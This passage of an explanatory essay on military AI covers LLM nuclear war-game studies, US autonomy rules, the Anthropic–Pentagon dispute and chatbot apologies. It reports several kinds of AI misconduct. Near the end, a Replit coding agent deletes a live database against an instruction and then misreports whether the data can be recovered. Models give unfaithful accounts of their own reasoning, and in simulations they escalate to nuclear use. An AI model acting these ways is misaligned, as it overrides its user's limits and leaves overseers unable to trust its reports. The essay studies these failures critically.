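Based on earlier studies, League and Dawson, analysts at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, a US nuclear weapons laboratory, expected escalation when they ran a small test of their own. Their models set their own aims and wrote free-form moves in a border dispute between two nuclear powers. The crisis ended without war, though with nuclear demonstrations. Giving one side new tactical nuclear weapons did not change this outcome. When the researchers told that side to resolve the dispute on its own terms, the game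 turned nuclear. Because they ran each version only a few times, they cannot tell whether the goals or the free-form moves explain the difference from Payne's results. They propose a few hundred runs with one model and one scenario, varying the goals and the move format separately.

Ankit Panda and Andrew Reddie offer a different explanation in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate* (2026). They argue that models learn from a literature full of threats and deterrence, with much less about how to back down or accept defeat. Governments also exaggerate in public how willing they are to use nuclear weapons, since deterrence depends on being believed, and they keep their doubts private. This could explain why models produce escalation so fluently. It cannot be the whole explanation, because Touchent changed a single model's launch rate by changing one instruction, without changing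 its training.

### From a game to a war

These results are weak evidence of what a model would do in a real crisis, because a model may treat the exercise as fiction or as a game to win. Touchent presented the decision as a board game because some models, particularly Claude Sonnet, refused to answer when asked directly whether to launch. A plainer question may therefore produce a safer response, but refusals are not a dependable safeguard. Jensen and colleagues asked policy questions about real countries and rarely received a refusal. A military staff would also probably ask for options or an assessment rather than whether to start a nuclear war.

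A fixed list of options can make a model look more decisive than it would be in a conversation. When Jensen and colleagues added "None of the above" to a sample of questions, models chose it in 12 of 64 escalation answers. Across all the topics they tested, the alternatives mostly combined existing options or attached conditions, such as diplomacy backed by pressure. But planners also give leaders short lists of options, so this feature of the experiments is not entirely artificial.

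League and Dawson note that war games make people behave unrealistically too, giving them a strong bias towards action. Neither Payne nor Jensen and colleagues had human players face the same choices as the models. Lamparth and colleagues did compare models with people, but left out nuclear weapons. These studies therefore do not establish that models are more willing than people to use nuclear weapons under the same rules. Payne compares his models with the history since 1945, in which no leader has used nuclear weapons in a crisis between great powers, but those leaders knew that the consequences were real.

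Panda and Reddie conclude that games between models provide evidence about models, not about how people would fight a nuclear war. Payne largely agrees and writes that nobody proposes letting language models make nuclear decisions. No state is known to do so. The simulations would matter much more for a government that planned to let a model make those decisions than for one that uses a model to summarise reports.

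### Advice to a leader under time pressure

A model could still influence a nuclear decision without having the authority to make it. In a crisis, it might summarise intelligence, estimate the enemy's intentions and draft options, and the leader might have only minutes to read its output. Payne's games include examples of how such advice could mislead.

Claude's forecasts were within 50 points of the opponent's actual action on 66% of turns. They were at least 200 points too low on 6%, including the last turn of the minerals game. A leader could receive good forecasts for days and then a confident but badly mistaken one when it mattered most. Automation bias could make this worse, because the earlier good forecasts would discourage checking.

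The wording of a recommendation can also hide its danger. In the game where GPT-5.2 chose a series of tactical nuclear strikes, it described them as "controlled" and "strictly limited to military targets". On the same turn, the accident rule turned them into all-out nuclear war. Payne's rules produced the accident, but a real leader who read only the summary would see the reassuring words but not the risk of losing control.

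Summaries can also remove disagreement between sources. In 1983 Petrov could compare a satellite alarm with ground radar that showed nothing. If a model had combined the two into one sentence giving a high probability of attack, he could not have made the comparison that supported his doubt. Showing each source separately would preserve the disagreement, but staff would have more to read. Staff could also ask the model the same question several times and report every answer, which would reveal inconsistencies but not an error repeated in every answer.

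There is little direct evidence of how strongly such advice would influence a head of government. The experiments on students, cadets and soldiers involved other tasks, and a president has advisers who can object. The chatbot's false report about a Chinese ship's cargo suggests that a model's mistake can get partway through a military hierarchy, though people stopped that operation in time.

### Promises of human control

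Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have promised, in varying terms, to leave any decision on nuclear use to people. Jensen and colleagues list the United States, Russia, China, the United Kingdom, France, India and Pakistan, but not Israel or North Korea. In November 2024, US President Joe Biden and Chinese President Xi Jinping jointly affirmed the principle. Their statement was a political commitment, not a treaty, and gave neither country a way to inspect the other's command systems.

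The US Congress included a related principle in the defence authorisation act for 2025, which states as policy that AI should not compromise the requirement for a person to act when the military carries out a president's nuclear decision. The Biden administration's 2022 Nuclear Posture Review was broader and promised a human in the loop for actions critical to informing the decision as well as carrying it out.

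Even under the broader promise, an officer who forwards a model's summary counts as a human in the loop, whether or not the officer has checked it against the original reports. A promise about the decision to use nuclear weapons does not settle whether software may classify a radar track as a missile or choose which warnings reach the leader first. It also does not guarantee that the leader will know which parts of a briefing a model wrote, or have time to ask for the evidence behind them.

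## Rules that require a human decision

The promises to keep people in charge of nuclear weapons are short political statements. For conventional weapons, the United States has a more detailed rule, Directive 3000.09, whose current version is the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). It lets the military field weapons that attack without a person's approval if they pass certain tests and reviews, and it does not cover most software that recommends targets. Officials often cite the directive when reporters ask about AI and killing. In May 2026 a Pentagon official told CNN that under the directive a human operator "has always been in the loop", according to Lyngaas in *The Pentagon keeps promising to follow the law when using AI*, but the text does not require this.

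### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The directive classifies weapons by who selects the target. A weapon that selects its own targets counts as autonomous even if an operator can stop it. A semi-autonomous weapon is meant to attack only individual targets or "specific target groups" that an operator has selected. Such a group can be a particular formation of tanks, but not every tank of a certain model. An officer who fires a missile at a column of tanks she has seen is therefore using a semi-autonomous weapon. If she sends the missile to search a valley and attack any tank of a certain model, the weapon is autonomous.

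Both kinds must allow people to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The directive leaves "appropriate" undefined because the time available for judgment varies. A ship's crew facing an incoming missile has seconds, while a staff planning a raid may have days. But without a definition, nobody could use the phrase to show that a 20-second review was too short.

The directive's testing rules are more concrete and require the military to test a weapon's hardware and software in realistic conditions, including against an enemy who adapts. A weapon that cannot finish an attack within the time and area its operator intended must stop the attack or prompt the operator for more input. Software changes require new tests. The controls must show trained operators what the system is doing and how to switch its functions off. The directive lists human error and faulty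 interaction between people and machines as possible causes of failure, so it covers much of what went wrong with Patriot. Its aim is to reduce mistaken attacks to "acceptable levels", which it distinguishes from the lowest possible level.

Autonomous weapons also need a senior review. Two under secretaries of defense and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must approve each weapon before formal development and again before troops use it. Semi-autonomous weapons are exempt, and supervised systems that defend bases, ships or vehicles by attacking objects such as incoming missiles are too. The second exemption would probably cover Patriot's automatic mode. The deputy secretary of defense can waive the review when the military need is urgent.

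Outsiders cannot tell how well the review works. No weapon was known to have gone through it as of 2019, according to a congressional research report cited by Human Rights Watch (2023). An official later told campaigners that he could not comment on individual systems. The military may have proposed no weapon that needed a review, designed its weapons to fit the exemptions, or kept the reviews secret.

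### Why software that recommends targets falls outside it

The directive does not apply to systems "that are not weapon systems". The Maven Smart System cannot fire anything, so on an ordinary reading the directive, including its testing rules, does not apply to it. However, the directive takes its definition of "weapon system" from a separate Pentagon dictionary, and a lawyer could argue that software connected directly to launchers is part of a weapon system. Even then, the software would need testing but no senior review, because the directive treats identifying, cueing and prioritising targets as semi-autonomous functions if an operator still decides what to attack.

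If the United States built a system like Lavender, it could therefore put 37,000 names on a list without the approval of these three officials, although it would need their approval twice for a drone that searched an empty desert for tanks. Peter Asaro, a co-founder of the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, says in Scientific American's *How Anthropic’s safety-first ethos collided with the Pentagon* that such lists essentially automate targeting even though they fall outside the narrow definition of an autonomous weapon.

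The directive's concept of a mistake is also poorly suited to decision support. The directive is meant to prevent "unintended engagements", which it defines mainly as force against people or objects that commanders did not intend to attack. In Minab the missiles hit a building that was on the target list. A lawyer might still call the strike unintended, since nobody has suggested that commanders meant to kill children, but the Tomahawks would have passed a test of whether they hit their assigned coordinates.

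Other rules do cover decision support. The law of war requires commanders to verify targets and limit civilian harm whatever tools they use. Lyngaas reports that it makes commanders responsible but sets no explicit limits on where in the kill chain AI may be used. Gary Corn, a former legal adviser on the Joint Staff, told him that investigators of a mistaken strike would ask whether it was reasonable to rely on the intelligence and on any AI output. A commander can hardly judge this without knowing how often the software is wrong, and the directive does not require anyone to measure the error rate of software like Maven.

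The Pentagon's five AI principles, adopted in 2020, apply to all its AI. One of them calls for auditable methods and data sources. When reporters asked about the strike that killed Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, CENTCOM could not establish whether Maven had assisted it, so the principle had apparently not produced records that would show this.

### Changes in 2026

The Pentagon revised its targeting doctrine in April 2026 without announcing the change. *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report carried by NDTV, quotes a new chapter that envisions "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". It describes current practice as human in the loop, so this would be a shift to human on the loop. The chapter also says future wars may require fully autonomous systems. It acknowledges serious moral and legal dilemmas and calls for clear ethical guidelines,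 but does not supply them.

The Pentagon told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions. That statement is compatible with the new chapter, which is about the future. But outsiders cannot check how the doctrine treats present operations, because the latest public edition dates from 2018.

The directive was still in force in May, when Emil Michael, the under secretary of defense for research and engineering, told a Senate subcommittee that it "absolutely needs updating", according to The Cipher Brief's *AI, Autonomous Weapons, and the Pentagon’s $55 Billion Bet on Future War*. His examples were autonomous mine-hunting in the Strait of Hormuz and a space interceptor that might have to hit a missile within 90 seconds of launch. Both are good arguments for speed, but they involve attacking objects, so they do not support letting software choose which people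 to attack.

In June, President Trump signed a memorandum that ordered an update of the directive and barred companies from disabling AI models that the military has deployed (Constantin, 2026, *Trump signs memo putting 'most advanced AI' into military hands*). Formosa Deportiva's *El Pentágono ve un papel más amplio para la IA*, a Spanish version of the Bloomberg report, gives a 90-day deadline for the update, which would have been early September. It is unclear whether the Pentagon met it. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, argues for updating the definitions because people cannot agree on what "autonomous weapons" means.

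### The drone attack in Zaporizhzhia

On 6 July 2026 a Russian drone killed three civilians in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia, including a 19-year-old student. Digital Trends, summarising an investigation by The New York Times, reports that operators had programmed the drone to fly to a petrol station, where onboard software selected the object to attack, most likely propane tanks. The drone failed to reach its target and exploded nearby. Investigators recovered a small Nvidia computer, and Ukrainian officials said its code showed which types of object the system was trained to recognise and attack. An expert told the newspaper that this was the first documented case of a Russian drone with such software killing civilians.

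Directive 3000.09 does not bind Russia, but under its definitions the drone looks autonomous and would need a senior review, because a list of object types is not a target selected by an operator. Its makers could reply that the operators had selected the petrol station and that the software only guided the drone over the last stretch, which would make it semi-autonomous. The classification depends on whether the target was the station or the tanks.

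A serious review might have helped, because the directive requires reviewers to verify that a design takes account of risks to people and objects that are not targets, which should include what happens when the drone misses. But having a person choose the tanks on a screen might not have saved anyone. If the drone missed because of a fault in flight, the same three people could have died whoever had chosen the target. People also decided to send an explosive drone to a petrol station. According to the published account, software selected a target and civilians died, but there is no evidence in it that a bad selection by the software caused the deaths.

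The Tomahawks that hit the school in Minab flew to the coordinates they were given, and the directive does not require senior review for missiles used this way. Rules on autonomy mostly concern what a weapon does after launch. Even a perfect rule on autonomous weapons would not have corrected the mistake in Minab, which was in a database years before the launch.

### The two uses that Anthropic refused

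The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon was also partly about autonomous weapons. According to the company's court petition, as summarised in The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*, the Pentagon began using Claude in March 2025 under a usage policy for government customers. That September it insisted that the model be available for "all lawful uses". Anthropic says it agreed to drop every restriction except its bans on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

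Talks between the Pentagon and Anthropic collapsed in February 2026. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *The hypothetical nuclear attack that escalated the Pentagon’s showdown with Anthropic* reports that the Pentagon gave the company until 5:01 p.m. on a Friday to give way. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, refused, arguing that current AI systems are not reliable enough to power robotic weapons without putting troops and civilians at risk, and that surveillance law does not account for what AI can do with personal data.

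The reliability argument applies to today's models, so better ones could weaken it. The crisis simulations give it some support, because the same model could give different answers to the same question or change its choice when told to reason in another language. But those tests involved written decisions and did not measure how often a model guiding a drone would fail.

Anthropic also had to explain why a company should set such limits for an army. Amodei answered that the military makes operational decisions and that the two exceptions cover only broad areas of use, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Seeks Court Rehearing In Fight Against Pentagon Blacklisting*. A supplier that states its limits openly also leaves the customer free to buy from someone else.

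The Pentagon's best argument is that elected governments and the law should decide how a country defends itself. A company does not answer to voters or a chain of command, and it might interpret its own exceptions in unexpected ways. A defence official said that Michael asked at a meeting whether Claude could help to shoot down a nuclear missile heading for the United States, and that Amodei replied in effect that the Pentagon could call and they would work it out. Anthropic called this "patently false" and said it had agreed to the use of Claude for missile defence. Whichever account is correct, a commander has good reason not to want to need a supplier's approval during an attack.

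Sean Parnell, the Pentagon's chief spokesman, said that the department had no interest in mass domestic surveillance or in deploying autonomous weapons. If that was true, Anthropic's exceptions would have restricted the department little at the time. They look more restrictive beside the April targeting doctrine, which envisages completely autonomous systems. Asaro suggested two explanations for the Pentagon's complaint that the exceptions contain too many grey areas. Surveillance may really be impossible to define in the age of AI, or officials may want the forbidden uses and not want to say so.

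The disagreement matters because "lawful" is a weak limit. The law does not explicitly bar AI from any step of the kill chain, and the Pentagon can rewrite Directive 3000.09 without Congress. When the Pentagon loosens its policy, a contract for all lawful uses permits more too, but an exception named in the contract stays in force until both parties agree to remove it.

By late February, officials said, OpenAI, Google and xAI had accepted "all lawful purposes" terms for unclassified work, and xAI had accepted them for classified systems as well. OpenAI had thus left the limits on its unclassified work to the law and Pentagon policy. The difference from Anthropic's terms may matter little for unclassified office tasks, but it matters more on the classified networks where staff choose targets and where Claude was already in use.

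Even Anthropic's terms would have allowed most decision support. Its exception covered fully autonomous weapons, so Claude could still sort intelligence or rank targets for an officer to approve. Nobody has shown that Claude ranked the school in Minab as a target, but if it did, both sides had accepted that kind of use.

### The supply-chain-risk cases

On 4 March, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth sent Anthropic notices designating it a supply chain risk under two laws. The designation stops defence contractors from using Claude in their work for the Pentagon, and the government normally reserves it for companies tied to foreign adversaries. Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, had suggested that the Pentagon simply cancel the contract.

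Anthropic challenged each designation in a different court. On 27 August Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco struck one down. Her ruling lets the Pentagon choose another supplier but forbids it to punish Anthropic for refusing its terms and criticising it (Popular AI, 2026, *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude*). She found that the government had wanted to make a public example of the company.

On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation, two to one. The majority said the department "reasonably feared" that Anthropic might design Claude to refuse tasks the department considered authorised (quoted in Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says Pentagon can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). The judges had no reason to doubt the company's good intentions but held that its motives were irrelevant. The government had by then dropped its claim that Anthropic could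 manipulate the government version of Claude after deployment, according to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer (2026, *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld*). The court thought it enough that Anthropic had trained the model and could in theory send updates.

Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. According to Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*, she argued that the government may not use this law to blacklist a company for enforcing limits it has openly declared. Her distinction between declared limits and sabotage is sensible, because a customer can plan only for the limits it knows about. The majority could answer that an officer whose software refuses a task has the same problem in either case. Anthropic points out that this reasoning could apply to almost any supplier that restricts how the government uses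 its product.

Anthropic asked for a rehearing on 13 October. The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, Morse (2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*) predicted that the full court would probably agree to rehear the case, because it had reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

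The two sides still describe the terms differently. On 20 November, Michael said on CNBC that Anthropic forbids using its software for battlefield management and weapons development, according to Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). That restriction is much broader than the two exceptions in Anthropic's petition, though he may have meant earlier terms. The cases concern procurement law and free speech, so they are unlikely to settle whether current models are reliable enough for autonomous weapons.

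### Congress and the United Nations

The Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission, a body of the US House of Representatives, announced a hearing on military AI in *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026). At a hearing in Washington on 16 September, witnesses told members of Congress that human approval may not be enough to ensure control over decisions made with AI. Oliverio (2026) reports their concern that the pace of AI targeting may leave no time to check a target, in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*. The commission can publicise such concerns but cannot pass legislation.

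Later that month, Democratic lawmakers wrote to defence officials that the Pentagon had put adopting AI ahead of governing it, and that this may have led to faulty operations, according to *Senators Seek Probe Of AI Errors In Military Operations* (Briseño, 2026). In November, *Questions for Congress* (Hathaway, Pushkin and Strawn, 2026) proposed questions for lawmakers to ask the Pentagon about AI targeting and the protection of civilians.

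The debate over the defence bill for fiscal 2027 has been partly about money. The Pentagon asked for $55 billion for its Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, which develops and fields drones and other uncrewed systems. That is about 244 times the $225 million the group had the year before. Senator Joni Ernst, who chaired the hearing at which Michael spoke, said the Pentagon was combining AI-driven targeting with autonomous munitions at a pace the directive was not designed for. A separate Senate bill deals with incident reporting by large suppliers of AI to the Pentagon. Such reports could reveal repeated software faults, but they may omit strikes on the wrong building because the supplier may never learn of them.

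International talks have also concentrated on autonomous weapons. *AI Warfare Is Outpacing Our Ability to Control It* (Hehir, 2026), an article calling for binding rules, counted 130 governments in favour of a treaty by April 2026, but there was still no treaty. The main talks take place in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, where states decide by consensus, so a single military power can block an agreement. The UN has also consulted governments and organisations on military AI in general, and the ICRC's 2025 submission was part of that process. The consultation can address decision support but has no binding force.

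A treaty limited to autonomous weapons might cover the drone in Zaporizhzhia but would not cover Lavender. Requiring a human decision would also not solve a problem Hehir raises, which is that the law weighs expected civilian harm against military advantage separately for each attack. An army that carried out 1,000 lawful strikes in a day, each killing ten civilians, would kill 10,000 civilians without necessarily breaking the rule on proportionality.

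### Turning a human decision into something testable

An officer who studies a target for an hour and one who clicks a button after 20 seconds both satisfy a rule that a human must decide. To tell them apart, an inspector would need requirements that a decision can fail to meet. The table lists five, with the nearest equivalent to each in existing rules and practices.

| Requirement | How an inspector could test it | Nearest existing rule or practice |
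|---|---|---|
| Time per target | Compare logged review times with a minimum for that type of target | The law's duty to do everything feasible, which sets no minimum |
| Independent evidence | Look for a dated source that the software did not use | US intelligence officers should check old target data against newer images |
| Authority to refuse | See whether a refused target stays off the list unless a named superior overrules the refusal in writing | The directive requires a way to deactivate weapon functions, but does not cover target lists |
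| Recorded reasons | Read the reasons given for approvals as well as refusals | The AI principles call for auditable methods and data |
| Measured rejection rate | Compare the share of targets refused with the share that are wrong in a separate sample | The directive requires tests of weapons, not of the people who review targets |

None of these rules sets a minimum review time or requires anyone to measure how often reviewers reject a target. The rules only partly cover the other three requirements. Directive 3000.09 comes closest to a system of inspection, but it applies only to weapon systems.

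A minimum review time for each target can be feasible even when there are many targets. General Michael Kurilla, who led CENTCOM until 2025, said the command had built a system that could attack more than 1,000 targets every 24 hours. If one officer approved 1,000 targets in that time, each would get about 86 seconds. Giving each target 30 minutes would take 500 hours of work a day, or about 63 reviewers on eight-hour shifts. A minimum time does not ensure attention, because a reviewer can leave a file open and do something else, so the rule must also require evidence that the reviewer looked for new information.

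Officials should have to record their reasons in the same way whether they approve or refuse a strike. According to ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*, a memorandum that Hegseth signed on 28 September requires an official who rejects a request for counter-drone equipment to sign an explanation and send it to a special task force. The memorandum does not govern strikes, and its aim of supplying equipment quickly is reasonable when troops face drone attacks. In targeting, the same rule would push people towards approval, because only refusals would mean extra work and questions from superiors.

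A rejection rate is hard to interpret without an independent estimate of how often the software is wrong, because reviewers who reject nothing may have excellent software or may not be checking. Suppose a separate team investigates a random sample of recommendations and finds that 10% are wrong, while reviewers reject 2%. Even if every rejection was correct, at least 8% of all recommendations were wrong and still approved. A headquarters could calculate this before a strike goes wrong and report the result to Congress in secret without naming any targets.

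Tracking these numbers can also distort reviewers' behaviour. If commanders demanded a rejection rate of 10%, reviewers could meet it by refusing valid targets at random, so the rate should prompt an investigation and not serve as a quota. Troops under fire cannot wait 30 minutes for a review, and a rule that required them to would soon be abandoned in a war. It would be sensible to allow shorter reviews for urgent cases, which would rarely include fixed buildings, provided that someone records who declared each case urgent and why.

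## A chatbot's regret over the Minab strike

In April 2026 Shane Harris, an American journalist who covers national security for The Atlantic, asked Claude, "How do you feel about the US military using you to select targets?" He read the reply to the audience at *AI at War*, De Balie's talk in Amsterdam on technology companies and national security.

According to the transcript in Fair Observer's *Is Anthropic the AI Messiah or a “Supply Chain Risk?”* (2026), Claude called its use in generating coordinates for air strikes "genuinely troubling" and as far from its purpose as it could imagine. It connected those coordinates with the deaths of children at an Iranian school and said that nobody had consulted it about becoming part of Maven. It also argued that people who approve hundreds of recommendations at a glance are not really deciding anything, and called this "automation bias with a human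 signature attached". Harris told the audience that he found the answer shocking and had expected the chatbot to avoid a political question.

### Mistakes in the answer

Claude wrongly said the school was in Tehran. The New Republic's *Claude Is Guilt-Ridden About the War* points out that Minab is on Iran's southern coast, a 16-hour drive from the capital. The magazine also disputes the number of children Claude said were killed, which it quotes as "more than 170". Fair Observer's transcript has "more than 180", and both figures are too high. Drop Site News, whose investigation is discussed in WBOI's *New report details airstrike on Iranian school* (2026), counted 120, the same as the Iranian prosecutor's figure for students. Early reports gave a total of 168 dead, so Claude may have applied a figure for all the victims to the children.

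The New Republic calls these errors lies, but "hallucination" fits the evidence better because a lie requires an intention to deceive. The magazine has a stronger case in criticising Harris for reading out the answer without correcting it. AI Included's *When An AI Said No*, a blog post written by Claude with a human partner, prints a transcript that leaves out the words about the school in Tehran without marking the cut, so readers cannot see the mistake. The post then praises the answer for its honesty.

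A third error matters more to the question of blame. Claude said that the AI had processed data a decade out of date and "flagged a building as a military target", and that humans had then approved it. In the published accounts, people had labeled the site as military years before Maven recommended it, and nobody has said how long the final review took. Claude therefore presented a disputed explanation as fact. The New Republic similarly suggests that the military trusted Claude's data on the morning of the strike, which nobody has shown.

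### Why the chatbot had no record of Maven

A language model can draw on what it learned in training and on the text it is given, which may include web pages or notes saved from earlier chats. Answering a question does not change the model. A company can run thousands of copies of one model at once, and a copy answering a journalist has no access to what another copy is doing for an army.

The military's copies of Claude were also on separate networks. GZERO Media (2026) reports that Claude had been running on classified networks since July 2025. Anthropic told an appeals court that it has no visibility into its models once the Pentagon has deployed them, according to Axios' *Anthropic* (2026). Newsday reports that, in the same filing, the company said it could not manipulate Claude there either. If Anthropic cannot see what happened on those networks, its public chatbot cannot have a record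 of it. Claude is also a family of models, so Harris may have been questioning a different version from the one in Maven.

Claude must have got its account of Minab from somewhere else, most likely news articles it had looked up or earlier messages in the conversation. Anyone who had followed the news could have written the sentence about not being consulted over Maven, although it sounds like a memory. When Fair Observer's author asked Claude the same question, the reply mentioned neither Maven nor the school. Claude said, more accurately, that it did not know the details of Anthropic's military contracts and could not see how government customers were using it.

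In The Next Web's *Anthropic's CEO says he doesn't know if Claude was used* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, also says of the strike that "we don't know exactly how these models were used". He still thought the military had followed the principle that a human makes the final decision. The Next Web objects that he could not know this without knowing how the military had used the model. He may have been relying on the American requirement that someone approve a strike, in which case he was probably right. But Claude's complaint was about approvals given at a glance, which a formal requirement does not rule out.

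### Testing the answer as an apology

Research on human apologies offers a way to judge the content of Claude's answer. *AI Apology* (Harland, Dazeley and colleagues, 2024) reviews studies of apologising machines and draws twelve components of an apology from the older literature on people. Its example is a waiter who spills coffee on a customer's book while looking at his phone. He could say sorry, admit that he was careless, acknowledge the damage, explain how it happened, replace the book and put the phone away. Few real apologies include all twelve components, and a minor accident does not call for them all.

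The philosopher Nick Smith calls the ideal apology for a serious wrong a categorical apology. *Who's Sorry Now* (Ashktorab, Buccella and colleagues, 2025) summarises its twelve features, which include a detailed factual record and an apologiser with the standing to accept blame. Smith uses the ideal as a benchmark, so an apology that lacks some features can still be worth something.

An expression of regret first needs a correct account of the harm, because victims need to know that the speaker understands what happened to them. Claude correctly said that an American strike had killed children at a school and that old data had played a part, but it got the city, the number of children and the AI's known role wrong. A parent from Minab could reasonably have doubted that Claude knew which school it was talking about.

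Harland and colleagues, drawing on the philosopher P. F. Strawson among others, argue that an admission of responsibility is valid only if the speaker's actions helped to cause the harm and the speaker understands and controls those actions. The copy of Claude that Harris questioned had no part in the strike, and nobody outside the investigation knows whether a copy in Maven contributed to it. Claude accepted no blame and pointed out that it does not control how Anthropic licenses it. In this case that was better than confessing, because Claude would have been claiming knowledge it lacked and could have drawn attention away from the people who left the record uncorrected.

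On one common account, regret is the wish to have made an earlier decision differently. The philosopher Louis Kort considers regret essential to an apology and holds that the speaker must specify what it is for. Claude said that it was troubled and that targeting was not a good use of it, but it named no decision of its own that it wished to reverse, and a bystander could feel the same concern. Claude also said that its concern was not a performance. In the reply to Fair Observer, it again used the words "genuinely troubling" and denied that its concerns were scripted. The repetition suggests that the model tends to answer this way, but it would do so whether or not there was any feeling behind the words.

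Claude offered no repair, and a chatbot could hardly do so, because it has no money to pay for medical care and no authority to open the investigators' files to the families.

Changed conduct is the easiest part to check from outside. A chatbot's promise in one conversation does not affect its behavior in others, because nothing said in a chat alters the model. To change its behavior, Anthropic would have to retrain it or add a safeguard. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's Claude Marked an Iranian School as a Military Target* reports that Vals, a company that evaluates AI models, gave several models satellite photographs of the Minab site from 2024 and 2025, which showed the wall between the school and the naval compound. Vals asked the models to mark military targets and counted how often a mark fell on the school. Claude Opus 5.5 marked the school in 69% of trials when told that the images were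 real and in 72% when told that they came from a video game, more often than any other model tested.

The test shows that a model can describe the bombing of a school as deeply troubling and still fail to recognise that school in a photograph, so an expression of concern reveals little about performance. It does not show that Claude had a role in the February strike. Opus 5.5 came out five months after Harris's talk, and without results for earlier versions, nobody can tell whether it was better or worse.

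Claude's answer was a poor apology by these standards, but Claude may not have been apologizing. It never said sorry, Harris had asked only how it felt, and it was addressing an audience in Amsterdam, not the families. A fairer reading is that Claude expressed concern and then made an argument about hurried approvals, and that argument does not depend on what the chatbot feels. Jack Shanahan, the retired general who led Project Maven in its early years, has similarly said that a staff may have a thousand targets without knowing whether they are the right ones.

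Even a perfect apology from Claude would not have amounted to accountability, which requires an identifiable person or body to explain what happened, accept judgment on it, and bear consequences or make amends. Harris could keep asking questions, but the chatbot had no records to produce and would have lost nothing if he found its answers inadequate. Investigators can demand documents from an officer or a company and penalise either for refusing.

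### What people like in a chatbot's apology

Ashktorab and colleagues studied how people react when a chatbot apologises for its mistakes. They showed 162 people short conversations between a fictional user named Alice and a chatbot that made one of three errors. It suggested nursing or teaching when Alice asked for career advice, cited an article that did not exist, or got the time of a booking wrong. For each error, participants compared three apologies in pairs and chose the one they preferred.

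The rote apology was just "I'm sorry". The explanatory one gave a cause, such as a missed difference in time zones. The empathic one described the effect on Alice, such as the hours a false reference could waste. The same correction followed every apology, so participants chose only between wordings.

Participants generally preferred the explanation, but they favoured the empathic version for the biased career advice because it acknowledged the emotional effect, and they had no clear preference in the case of the invented reference. They seemed to care how the chatbot apologised even though they did not see it as a person. When the researchers asked them to comment on its human qualities, about two-thirds of the answers said that it lacked emotions, consciousness or similar traits.

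The experiment does not show that a chatbot that apologises well will be more reliable afterwards. The researchers wrote the apologies themselves, and in every conversation the correction worked and Alice was satisfied. Nobody used the chatbot again to see whether it repeated the mistake. The explanations were also not based on a diagnosis of a fault. The one for the invented reference was a general statement about generating text from patterns in training data, which a chatbot could give for almost any error.

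A reassuring apology can even do harm. Suppose that 10 of a chatbot's next 100 references are false and that a user checks 50 of the 100 at random. She will find about five false ones. If a convincing apology persuades her to check only 20, she will find about two, although the chatbot is as reliable as before.

Designers who want to restore trust may also have a reason to choose explanations for their effect rather than their accuracy. Ashktorab and colleagues cite a study by Kim and Song in which human-like agents regained more trust by blaming themselves, while machine-like agents regained more by blaming their surroundings. The cause of a fault does not depend on how human-like the agent is, so a company that chose explanations by how much trust they restored would sometimes give users the wrong one.

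### A wrong explanation from a coding agent

In July 2025 an AI agent gave its user a much fuller confession after a serious mistake. Jason Lemkin, a software investor, was building an application with an agent from Replit, whose tools write and run code on request. He had told the agent to make no further changes, but it deleted his live database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives and nearly as many companies. In messages that Lemkin posted online, the agent admitted the deletion, said it had panicked and called the deletion a catastrophic error of judgement.

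The agent also told Lemkin that he could not recover the data by rolling back the database. He tried it, and it worked. The agent's confession described the main harm correctly and accepted responsibility in strong terms, but it was wrong about whether the data could be recovered, which was what Lemkin most needed to know. If he had trusted the agent because of its frankness, he might have given up on the data.

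"Panicked" is also a doubtful explanation. A person might explain such a mistake that way, and the model had learned from a great deal of human writing. The explanation also gave Replit's engineers nothing to fix. Amjad Masad, the company's chief executive, apologised and announced that Replit would automatically separate development databases from live ones. That change limits the damage an agent can do, whether or not its explanation is accurate.

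### Do models know why they did something?

Researchers can test a model's account of its reasons by planting a cause and seeing whether the model mentions it. In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023), Turpin and colleagues gave models multiple-choice questions with a cue that pushed them towards a particular answer. In one version, the correct answer to every example in the prompt was A. In another, the user suggested a wrong answer, which reduced one model's accuracy by as much as 36%. The models wrote plausible explanations for their wrong answers, but only one of the 426 that the researchers examined mentioned the cue.

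Newer models that write out their reasoning before answering did better, but still often left out what had influenced their answers. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) put hints into questions and looked at the cases where a hint had changed the answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of these cases on average, and DeepSeek's R1 in 39%. Both models are old, so the percentages may not hold for current ones. The experiments also tested explanations written before the answer, whereas Lemkin's agent gave its reasons afterwards, when it could easily produce a story to fit the result.

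Another method is to look inside the model. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), also from Anthropic, traced how a small version of Claude added 36 and 59. One set of features estimated the rough size of the sum while another worked out the last digit, and the model combined the two to get the correct answer. When the researchers asked how it had done this, it wrongly said it had used the method taught in schools, adding the six and the nine and carrying the one.

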